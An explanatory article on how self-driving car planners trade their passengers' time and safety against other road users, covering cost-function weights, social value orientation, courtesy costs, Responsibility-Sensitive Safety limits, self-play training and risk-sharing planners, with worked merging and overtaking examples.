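# How self-driving cars weigh their own passengers against other road users

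## Why does a self-driving car have to decide how much to give way?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving within its approved conditions. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers with no driver on board. AVs work in mixed traffic, which means they share roads with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and they often need the same space at the same time as someone else. Traffic law settles many of these conflicts, but not all of them. For example, it is usually legal for a driver with right of way either to hold speed or to slow down and let someone in.

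Merging into dense traffic is the standard example. A self-driving car's lane ends, and the cars in the next lane are so close together that it can't move over unless someone makes a gap. Many research examples use highway on-ramps, but a lane that ends on a city street poses the same problem. Robotaxis currently face it mostly on city streets because Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, suspended freeway driving across the United States in November 2026, as Hogan (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

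In one trial in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025), the self-driving car starts behind the other cars, only one of which will yield, and it can't tell which. It can't merge by waiting, so it has to speed up, draw level with a car, test whether that car will drop back, and if not, try the next one. These moves make its passengers uncomfortable for a few seconds and delay whoever yields. To rank such moves against waiting, the software needs some way to weigh its passengers' interests against everyone else's.

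### How a planner picks a motion

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses the car's motion for the next few seconds. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) describes a planner simple enough to follow step by step, built for one-tenth-scale cars crossing at an intersection. It considers a short list of possible accelerations, each held for 1.5 seconds, and predicts where both cars would be for every pairing of its own acceleration with the other car's. It then scores the results with a cost function, the formula a planner uses to compare candidate motions, and picks an acceleration based on the scores. On the physical car, the planner repeats this process a hundred times a second.

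Each car's cost function has three parts:

cost = θ₁ × (deviation from desired speed) + θ₂ × (effort of accelerating or braking) + θ₃ × (closeness to the other car)

The θs are weights that the designers choose. The sum doesn't include the other driver's lost time. A car with this cost function will still brake for someone, but only because getting close to them increases the car's own total.

It would be easy to take this for neutrality. But leaving a term out of a sum is the same as including it with a weight of zero. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) makes the zero visible, in a study of how AVs choose routes rather than how they merge. It gives each AV a reward, which is a cost with the sign flipped:

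reward = −(own travel time) − β × (travel time the car adds for everyone else)

The added travel time comes from comparing two runs of the traffic simulation, one with the car and one without. The designer has to choose a value for β, even if it is zero, in which case the car minimises only its own travel time.

The benchmarks that researchers use to compare planners contain the same choice. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for the original score of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark:

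score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC and DAC are multipliers that cut the score, to zero in the worst case, NC for collisions and DAC for leaving the drivable area. TTC stands for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. *MORE* (2026) explains that NC counts only collisions for which the AV is responsible. The surrounding cars replay their recorded paths and can't be held up, so a planner that would delay real drivers loses no points for it.

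Bench2Drive, a benchmark with simulated cars that do react, puts more weight on making progress. Under one of its two scoring protocols, each instance of driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70, compared with 0.60 for hitting another vehicle.

Planners in commercial service are far larger and harder to inspect. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, plus a separate onboard layer that checks those trajectories. Part of the training happens in simulation, where the software receives rewards and penalties that Waymo doesn't list in the post. Any such scheme still determines how much delaying a cyclist counts against a quicker trip, whether or not anyone at the company wrote that number down.

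### Too passive and too pushy

At the passive extreme, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) show in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* how it can happen even without a crowd. A robot and a pedestrian approach opposite sides of a doorway that is wide enough for both. If the robot first predicts the pedestrian's path as though the robot weren't there, and only then plans its own, the predicted path leaves it no room. The robot therefore dodges, although the pedestrian would probably have moved over a little. A self-driving car that makes the same mistake when merging into a dense lane will predict that no gap will ever open.

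Predicting the person's reaction helps only if the prediction is accurate. In the same doorway, a robot that misjudged how much room the pedestrian would make predicted that the person would rush into the gap, and planned an equally aggressive move in response. Misjudging how willing other people are to make room can make a planner too aggressive or too cautious.

It is also unsafe to assume that others won't cooperate at all. In an early crowd experiment, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, found that a planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their own planner, which had one. The problem persists despite much progress. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) still attributes frozen vehicles and unsafe manoeuvres to separating prediction from planning.

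A passive car holds up traffic and surprises the people behind it. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of California crashes involving AVs. In 57% of them, a human driver had rear-ended the AV, often because the AV had done something unexpected. That figure is a share of crashes rather than a crash rate, and it reflects the software of 2018, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous AVs are now. *SVBRD-LLM* (2025) found that AVs slowed about three times as much as human-driven cars before a lane change and needed larger gaps in dense traffic.

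An overly cautious car may also fail to merge at all. In merging trials in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a planner that consistently overestimated risk had a merge rate of 37.5%, against 75% for one that inferred whether the neighbouring car would yield. With only 20 runs, the exact figures don't mean much, but the gap is wide. Waymo now wants its cars to be "confidently assertive", according to a manager there quoted in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025).

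A pushy self-driving car saves its passengers time by making another driver brake, and if that driver reacts late, the crash involves them both. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that as planners got better at optimising, their behaviour went from too conservative to too aggressive. If that is right, some of the politeness of early self-driving cars was never a design decision. A weak planner with a selfish cost function hangs back because it can't find a way in, while a stronger planner with the same cost function finds one, which may be through the space in front of whoever is most likely to brake.

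### Social value orientation

Researchers use a scale from psychology, social value orientation (SVO), to describe how much a self-driving car should give way, or how much another driver is likely to. SVO is how much weight a person or machine gives to another's outcome relative to its own.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a common way to measure it, the slider measure. It has six main questions, and each asks the participant to divide money with a stranger along a fixed range. One range runs from 50 for you and 100 for the stranger up to 85 each. Another runs from 100 for you and 50 for the stranger to the reverse. The stranger has no move to make, so there is nothing to gain by being strategic. The score is an angle:

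SVO angle = arctan [ (average given to the other − 50) / (average kept for oneself − 50) ]

On a chart with one's own payoff along the bottom and the other person's up the side, this is the direction in which someone's choices point from the centre, at 50 and 50. All the possible directions together form a ring, and researchers name four of them. In driving research the angle usually goes straight into a planner's objective:

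U = cos(φ) × own outcome + sin(φ) × other's outcome

Here φ is the SVO angle, and U is the total that the driver or planner tries to maximize. The table lists the four types in this formula beside the slider's cut-offs.

| Type | φ in driving research | Weight on own outcome | Weight on other's outcome | Range on the slider measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | above 57.15° |
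| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Egoistic (individualistic) | 0° | 1 | 0 | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | below −12.04° |

The cut-offs follow from the questions. A participant who always gives the stranger as much as possible averages 70 for themselves and 86.67 for the stranger, which works out at 61.39°, and nobody can score 90°. Prosocial participants who maximise the joint total can score between 37.09° and 52.91°, because one question has the same total at every point and leaves them indifferent. Murphy and colleagues put each boundary halfway between neighbouring types, so this one is at 57.15°, halfway between 52.91° and 61.39°.

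Most people score as prosocial on the slider measure. When Murphy and colleagues gave it to students at a European university in two sessions, 58% and 64% were prosocial, most of the rest were individualistic, and 2 to 3% were competitive. Most students stayed in the same category from one session to the next.

A worked case shows what the formula does. A driver in the through lane can brake to let an AV merge. Braking costs the driver 2 units, counting lost time and discomfort together, and getting in is worth 4 units to the AV. Holding speed leaves both at zero. The driver brakes if

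−2 × cos(φ) + 4 × sin(φ) > 0

which is the same as tan(φ) > 0.5, or an angle above about 27°. An egoistic driver holds speed and a prosocial one brakes. In general the threshold is the loss divided by the gain. If the AV stood to gain 8 units, an angle of just over 14° would be enough. The formula works the same way when the AV is the one being asked to brake.

The angle means nothing until designers decide how many seconds of delay equal one hard stop. Two planners both set to 45° can drive quite differently if their designers weighted discomfort differently.

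Slider scores can't be put straight into this calculation, because the two scales don't match. Anyone who followed the formula exactly, with φ anywhere from about 24° to just under 45°, would give the same six answers on the slider measure and score 37.09°. Anyone with φ between just above 0° and 22° would score 7.82°. The slider measure therefore sorts people into bands, and it does so by how they divide money, not by how they drive. The 30 healthy volunteers in a psychiatric study, Lévay, Bajzát and Unoka (2021), *Expectation of Selfishness From Others in Borderline Personality Disorder*, averaged about 33°, but that doesn't show that the average person would brake.

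A single angle also cannot express how much a driver cares about themselves or others, because it sets only the balance between the two. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that this lumps together a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own outcome and little about anyone else's, and a reckless one, who cares little about both. The difference matters to anyone merging in front of them. The paper also points out that drivers rarely know where others are going, so they can realistically consider only things like other people's safety and comfort. Researchers still use the single angle, probably because one number is easy to estimate and set. For example, *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies the same sine and cosine weights to travel delay, including for negative angles.

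### Games, leaders and followers

So far the driver has been deciding alone. In a real merge both sides choose, and each side's result depends on both choices. Game theorists call this a game. The merging car can go or wait, and the driver in the lane can brake or hold speed. The numbers from before still apply, but now if the merging car goes while the driver holds speed, they crash and lose 50 units each.

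A best response is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other player does. If the merging car goes, the driver's best response is to brake, because losing 2 is better than losing 50. If the car waits, the driver's best response is to hold speed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two: the car goes and the driver brakes, or the car waits and the driver holds speed. The definition gives no reason to expect one over the other.

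In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first, taking into account how the follower will respond. If the merging car leads, it goes and the other driver brakes. Schwarting and colleagues say this model naturally fits a four-way stop, where the order of arrival decides who leads. At a merge, the leader is often unclear, so they compute a Nash equilibrium instead. Other planners assign the role of leader. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes one that makes the self-driving car the leader and has it plan around the human driver's best response.

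In this game, even a completely egoistic driver, with an SVO angle of 0°, brakes to avoid a crash because the AV is already coming across. In the earlier case the AV was waiting, and braking was a favour that required an angle above 27°. The two kinds of braking look much the same from outside, which is a problem for any method that infers a driver's SVO from when they brake.

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

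Researchers use the word "calibrated" for three separate properties of an AV, and a car can have any one of them without the others.

If the planner estimates another driver's social value orientation at 40°, that driver should go on to brake and leave gaps as someone with that orientation would.

Another kind of calibration, calibrated prosociality, concerns how much weight the AV itself gives to other people. Its designers set a target, such as an SVO angle or a limit on the delay the car may cause, and then check the car's measured behaviour and outcomes against it. The algorithm of Schwarting and colleagues separates this choice from its estimates of other drivers, updating everyone else's SVO in one step and choosing the AV's in another. A car could therefore estimate other drivers' SVOs perfectly and use them to cut in front of the drivers most willing to give way.

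The remaining meaning is that the planner's confidence should match how often it is right. Across all the times it gives an 80% chance that a driver will yield, the driver should yield about 80% of the time. This matters more when the car's caution depends on its confidence. The controller of Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, for example, tightens its safety constraints while another driver's character is unclear and relaxes them as it becomes clearer. If the controller were overconfident, it would relax them too early.

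## How is concern for other road users written into a planner?

Once designers have decided how much weight an AV should give to other people, they have to turn that decision into something a planner can compute. In the earlier merge, now viewed from the AV's side, getting into the lane is worth 4 units to its passengers, and the driver behind would lose 2 units by braking. If we assume that this driver will brake, the AV only has to decide whether its passengers' gain justifies the other driver's loss.

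### Weighting the other driver's outcome

With an SVO-weighted reward, the AV merges if

4 × cos(φ) − 2 × sin(φ) > 0

which holds for any angle below about 63°. An egoistic car merges, and so does a prosocial one, because the passengers gain more than the driver loses. Only a car much closer to altruistic waits.

The result depends on the units of the 4 and the 2. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (Ozkan and Ma, 2021) defines a cost of this kind for an AV with a human driver following it. The AV's part is the square of its gap error, in metres. The driver's part is the square of the difference between their speed and the speed limit, in metres per second. At 45°, a gap error of one metre counts the same as a one metre per second difference between the driver's speed and the limit. If speeds were in kilometres per hour, the driver's part would be 13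 times as large, and a car at 45° would behave as one at about 86° does when speeds are in metres per second.

MOBIL, a common rule for simulating human lane changes, avoids the problem by measuring everything as acceleration. As Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, a driver changes lanes if

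own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

Here p is a politeness factor, typically 0.5, and the threshold is typically 0.1 m/s². Suppose merging lets a car accelerate by an extra 1 m/s², reduces the new follower's acceleration by 1.5 m/s², and affects nobody in the old lane. The total is 0.25 m/s² at p = 0.5, so the car merges, but −0.5 m/s² at p = 1, so it stays in its lane. The units now match, but the formula uses acceleration at one moment as a proxy for everything a driver might mind, including how long the delay lasts.

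MOBIL also includes only two followers, but braking in dense traffic can spread back along the lane. The designer then has to decide how to combine many people's losses. The table shows the AV's decision with ten cars behind the gap.

| How the planner combines the losses | Loss it counts | AV merges if its angle is below |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with each driver losing 2 | 20 | 11° |
| Sum weighted by closeness, with each driver losing 2 | 5.9 | 34° |
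| Average, with each driver losing 2 | 2 | 63° |
| Average, with only the nearest driver losing 2 | 0.2 | 87° |

If a planner simply adds up the losses to other drivers, ten small delays far outweigh the passengers' interests, and a prosocial car may wait for a very long time. Averaging the losses prevents that, but if nine of the ten drivers lose nothing, their presence lowers the penalty for cutting off the tenth.

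Valiente and colleagues add up the other vehicles' rewards but divide each reward by a power of that vehicle's distance from the AV. The second row assumes evenly spaced cars and a weight that halves when the distance doubles. Psychological research doesn't help much in choosing between these rules, because people answer the slider measure about one stranger at a time.

### Charging only for added inconvenience

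Ozkan and Ma's cost has another weakness. If a jam further ahead is slowing everyone down, the AV's cost goes up even though the AV did nothing to cause it. The courtesy cost of Sun and colleagues counts only what the AV's plan adds:

AV's cost = own cost + courtesy weight × max(0, driver's cost under the AV's plan − driver's cost in the baseline)

The baseline is what would have happened to the driver otherwise. At the merge, the driver would have carried on undisturbed. The plan therefore adds 2 units, and the AV merges if the courtesy weight is below 2.

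A real planner can also choose how to merge. In simulations with one-tenth-scale cars, a selfish AV cut in close and the human driver had to brake. As Sun and colleagues raised the courtesy weight, the AV left a larger gap, until the driver could maintain speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous AV slowed down and merged behind the human driver.

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines, in which the AV is absent, does everything it can to help the driver, or carries on as before. All three produce the same result at this merge, but the results differ if the roles are reversed and a human wants to merge in front of the AV. The AV can brake, which leaves its passengers 2 units worse off, or hold its speed, which keeps the human out and leaves them 4 units worse off.

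If the baseline is a road without the AV, holding speed adds 4 units to the human's cost, and the AV brakes once the courtesy weight exceeds 0.5. But if the baseline is the AV carrying on as before, the human would have had to wait anyway, so holding speed adds nothing to the human's cost and the AV never brakes, however high the courtesy weight is.

The same split appeared in a simulation where a human was turning right into the path of an AV. The AV went first under the carry-on baseline and slowed down under the other two. In effect, the baseline assigns a right of way before the courtesy weight has any influence.

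The max(0, …) in the formula means that the AV gets no credit for making a driver better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this with psychological research in which people gave losses more weight than equal gains. That is a good reason to avoid making people worse off, but a weaker one for giving no weight to making them better off.

Courtesy to one driver can also inconvenience another. In another simulation, the AV had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle while a human driver approached in that lane and a third car waited behind the AV. With a high enough courtesy weight, the AV backed up to block the third car until the human driver had passed. Its cost function included courtesy only to the human driver. Sun and colleagues leave open how a car should be courteous to many people at once.

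They also estimated a courtesy weight from real drivers, using 100 lane changes on a California highway. With the courtesy term, the planner's paths were closer to what drivers did in 53 other lane changes. The estimated weight was 98,900, compared with 1.0 for reaching the target lane. The two terms have different scales, so this doesn't mean the drivers cared far more about courtesy than about changing lanes.

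It also doesn't follow that an AV should copy the weight the drivers gave other road users. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might set it higher, particularly when the car has no passengers. An empty robotaxi has no passengers to delay, although a customer may be waiting for it.

### Separating goals from safety and comfort

*SocialDriveGen*, which rejects the single angle, uses two settings to generate simulated drivers:

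reward = λ × [cos(φ) × own safety and comfort + sin(φ) × other's safety and comfort] + own goal

The angle φ still sets the balance between the two people. The new setting, λ, controls how much anyone's safety and comfort matter compared with the driver's goal, such as completing a lane change. A selfish driver has a high λ and an angle of 0°, while a reckless one has a low λ. The formula leaves out the other driver's goal because drivers can rarely observe it.

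At the merge, count the AV's 4 units as its goal and the other driver's 2 units as lost safety and comfort. Leaving aside the AV's own discomfort, it merges if

4 > 2 × λ × sin(φ)

With λ at 1, the AV merges at every angle, even 90°. Under the single-angle formula, it would have waited at 90° because its own goal would have had no weight.

The formula looks less convincing when the roles are reversed and the human wants to merge. The AV ignores the human's 4 units for getting into the lane because they reflect someone else's goal, so it holds its speed unless the human's safety or comfort is also at stake. Yet a driver signalling at the end of a closing lane clearly wants to merge, even though drivers can't see each other's destinations.

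In the paper's own test, changing λ had a clearer effect than changing the angle. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 raised the drivers' score on their own goals from 0.37 to 0.69. Moving the angle from 0° to 45° reduced the share of scenarios with close encounters from 67.3% to 63.6%, and moving it from 0° to −45° raised the share to 72.7%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/55, so they probably come from 55 scenarios, and the changes amount to two or three of them.

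### Limits that no weight can override

In a weighted sum, a large enough time saving can always outweigh a smaller safety margin. Designers who don't want that can add hard limits, which rule out some motions before the planner compares the rest. A simple limit in the lane-change model MOBIL rules out any lane change that would make the car behind in the new lane brake harder than a set rate, typically 4 m/s².

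The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It puts five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
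- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the minimum safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = vᵣ × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (vᵣ + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula imagines a bad case. The front car brakes at B, the hardest braking that the model allows for. The rear car accelerates at a until it responds, then brakes at only b. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

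Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². These are illustrative values, not official ones. Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres

To merge without breaking the limit, the AV needs this distance to the car ahead, and the driver behind needs a safe distance to the AV. The table uses a response time of 1 second for that driver and leaves out the AV's length.

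| Assumed braking | AV to car ahead | Driver behind to AV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 4, B = 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 62.6 m | 105.8 m |
| b = 6, B = 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 40.6 m | 64.5 m |
| b = 4 m/s², no limit on B | 68.2 m | 87.6 m | 155.8 m |

Cars travelling two seconds apart at this speed have 40 metres between them. With any of these settings, the AV would have to wait for an unusually long gap or for someone to make one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher B covers more of what the front car might do but makes driving more defensive, and that normal traffic can't flow with no limit on B. They want regulation to settle the values. As well as serving as engineering constants, these values determine how long an AV's passengers, and everyone queuing behind them, have to wait.

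*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to verify that cars obeying the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rule for following distance don't collide. The guarantee holds only under the rule's assumptions, including a limit on how hard the front car brakes.

RSS allows an AV to cause some disturbance to other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a rule that would let a car change lanes only if all other cars could continue as they were, but rejected it because it would make AVs block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. A planner can use an SVO angle or a courtesy weight to decide whether to use that permission.

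If two gaps both pass the test, an egoistic AV takes the one that gets its passengers in sooner, while a courteous one may take the one where nobody has to slow down. But concern for others can't relax the limit, so an AV can't take a 30-metre gap that fails the test, even to spare ten drivers behind it a delay.

Valiente and colleagues combine a limit with a learned planner in a similar way. Their software estimates the time to collision for the planner's chosen action. If that time is too short, the planner instead picks the safe action that scores highest on its altruistic reward. It defaults to the safest action only when every action fails the test, because always doing so could make the car too timid and hold up traffic.

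### Planners that learn how to treat others

A planner trained purely by imitation has no explicit term for other people, so its developers can't make it more considerate by raising a weight. They train a neural network on recordings of human driving to do what the human did in each situation. At the merge, it takes roughly the gaps those drivers took, so it picks up their level of consideration. It can fail in situations the recordings rarely cover, as *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out. Being halfway into a gap that has started to close is probably one of them.

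In self-play, the planner learns by driving among copies of itself in simulation. For *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a single network this way for 1.6 billion kilometres without human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, rewards each road user for reaching its goal and penalises it for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration, among other things. Gigaflow sets the weights on these terms at random for each road user, and the network receives only the weights of the road user it is driving. After training, engineers can change the car's driving style by changing these reward weights, without retraining the network.

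None of the terms that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list covers the delay a car causes to others. The simulated cars still learned to take turns at merges, where a crash is bad for both cars. When an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one, cars in the far lane usually failed to merge at first, but later in training every car got through reliably. Self-interest was enough here because all the cars had learned the same conventions, which human drivers haven't learned.

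Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce this approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a network a tenth of the size. They give their weights in full, which makes it possible to see what a driving style amounts to. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. Hitting another vehicle costs

C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s)

where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 20 m/s, a crash costs a car with C = 1 as much as 12 waypoints. A car with C = 0.05 loses only 0.15, so it could come out ahead by crashing its way to the next waypoint.

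Late in training, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with C below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other car's C made little difference, which suggests that careful drivers have limited ability to prevent collisions with careless ones.

Even with every weight at its maximum, the cars didn't learn who should go first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the other. Hiding the lines changed the outcome in only one case.

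The cars also stopped for just 39% of pedestrians waiting at crosswalks, and in 15% of tests with a pedestrian already crossing, they drove in front of that person. The reward included nothing for letting a pedestrian cross or for giving way at a line. Gigaflow's larger network did much better on standard benchmarks, so some of these failures may come from the smaller model or shorter training. *SHRED* (2026) instead gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards.

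Another option is to add a little human driving to self-play. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained cars with a simple reward of plus 1 for reaching the destination and minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road. These cars drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps.

The researchers then trained a version with a penalty for straying from an imitation planner they had built from 30 minutes of human driving. In their videos, this version kept a greater following distance, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. *SPACeR* (2025) had already used a similar method with a much larger model of human driving.

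Cornelisse and colleagues tested their planners among replayed recordings of human traffic. The at-fault collision rate was 2.1% for pure self-play and 0.7% with the 30 minutes of human data. Pure imitation had a rate of 12.5% with the same 30 minutes, and still 1.6% after training on 52 days of driving.

The more considerate cars took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scenario, compared with 3.8 seconds for pure self-play. The replayed cars couldn't react, so the test couldn't measure how much time the considerate cars would save other drivers.

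Waymo's robotaxis are harder to place on any of these scales because the company's 2025 post doesn't list the rewards and penalties it uses in training.

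## Whose safety comes first, the passengers' or everyone else's?

Besides trading passengers' time and comfort against other people's, AV planners also trade their safety, even in ordinary driving. Hard limits such as a minimum following distance rule out the most dangerous motions, but the remaining ones differ in how much risk they carry and who bears it.

Much of the public debate has been about dilemmas, in which a car is bound to hit one person or another. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the report of a European Commission expert group, treats dilemmas as an extreme case of everyday risk management. A car in a dilemma may be very unsure what each option would lead to, and it can be hard to say when managing risk became choosing a victim. The planner sets the car's speed and how much room it leaves on every trip, including those that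 lead to a dilemma.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose an AV with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist on a two-way road while a car with only a driver approaches. The more room the AV leaves the cyclist, the closer it gets to the oncoming car. On a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible), the harm to the cyclist if the AV hit them would be 0.5, and the harm to the person in each car if the cars collided would be 0.2. Each person's risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do them. The numbers in the table are invented and are per billion passes.

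| Room left for cyclist | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with oncoming car | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10.8 |
| 1.5 m | 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 m | 2 | 30 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

An AV that counts only its passenger's risk leaves the cyclist 1 metre, and one that minimises the total risk leaves 1.5. Leaving 2 metres would be justified only if the cyclist's risk counted more than four times as much as anyone else's, and leaving 1 metre only if the passenger's counted more than about 3.4 times as much. People who disagree strongly about whose safety comes first could therefore still agree on 1.5 metres.

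How much room an AV leaves depends as much on the estimates as on the ethics. If the chance of hitting the oncoming car at 1.5 metres were 20 in a billion instead of 10, the total there would be 11, and an AV that weighted everyone equally would go back to leaving 1 metre.

The AV could also wait behind the cyclist until the other car has gone by. If waiting removes all the risk and delays the passenger by 20 seconds, a billion waits would add up to 634 years of passengers' time. Compared with passing at 1.5 metres, that is about 90 years of waiting, roughly a lifetime, for each unit of harm avoided, which is equivalent to one worst-possible injury. So a planner also has to decide how much delay to accept for greater safety, no matter whose safety it is.

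### A planner that divides risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), a preprint of a 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes a planner that makes such comparisons explicitly. The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. It then sorts the paths into classes by how acceptable they are and takes the best-scoring path from the highest class available.

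Risk is again the probability of a collision times its harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users are likely to go. For harm, Geisslinger and colleagues used US crash records to estimate the chance of a serious injury, with separate models for people in vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. A main input is how abruptly the crash would change a person's speed:

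change in A's speed = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 2,000 kg AV travelling at 50 km/h hits the back of a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 28.7 km/h and the AV's by 1.3 km/h. The harm model leaves out age, gender and property damage.

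A path has a different risk at each moment. The planner uses the highest of these values for each person, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent and can't simply be added up. It then scores the path on four principles:

- **Total risk:** the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality:** the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
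- **The worst-off:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

The planner must also keep risk within a limit. It may choose a path that exceeds the limit only when every available path does, and it then considers only risk, not comfort or progress. With a limit of 5 in a billion for any one person, the AV in the example would have to leave 1.5 metres or wait, because both other distances put somebody over the limit.

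Total risk and equality also favour 1.5 metres. All three distances score the same on the worst-off principle, because a cyclist who gets hit suffers a harm of 0.5 at each. The AV could improve this score by slowing down but not by moving over, even though the cyclist's risk is ten times as high at 1 metre as at 2.

The responsibility discount is always below 100%, so that the planner always gives some weight to the risk to a person who broke a rule. But the preprint's formula divides the total risk by the number of road users and doesn't divide the discount. With three road users and a discount above a third, this part of the score would improve as the rule-breaker's risk went up, which is the opposite of what Geisslinger and colleagues intend. Dividing the discount as well would fix this.

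The researchers ran two planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios: an ethical planner that weighted all the principles equally, and a selfish one that minimised only the AV's own risk. They then compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The AV's risks were similar under both planners, but the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical one. This is unsurprising because the ethical planner was minimising its own estimates of those risks.

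The simulated crashes, a more independent test, gave weaker support. The total harm to people outside the AV was about the same under the two planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in modelling risk and partly to the small number of crashes. They also left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated traffic couldn't react to the AV.

More recently, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) questioned whose estimate of risk the planner should use. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they point out that a cut-in can look safe from the AV but alarming to a driver who had the AV in their blind spot. Their planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision from both the AV's side and the other road user's. The second estimate depends on how well that person can predict what the AV will do.

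Researchers tested three versions in 683 simulated scenarios. An egoistic version counted only the AV's risk, another counted only other people's, and a third averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the averaging version raised the AV's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced other road users' risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. The averaging version's total risk was as low or lower in every comparison, though these percentages alone don't prove that, because they have different starting points.

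The purely altruistic version had the highest total risk. It put the AV at much more risk than the averaging version did, without making others consistently much safer. At T-junctions it even came closer to other vehicles than the egoistic version did, with an average closest distance of 3.6 to 4.0 metres compared with 4.1. These results count against designing a car to ignore its own passengers, although the surrounding vehicles again followed fixed paths and the researchers set by hand how predictable the AV was to others.

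The averaging version took other people's risk into account but still drove assertively at times. At one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its motion well, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back when they couldn't.

### What people say they want

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the ceiling for society to agree on, and propose user studies as the next step. Earlier surveys suggest that agreement will be difficult, because people want different things from their own car and from everyone else's.

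*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys conducted in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save only one pedestrian.

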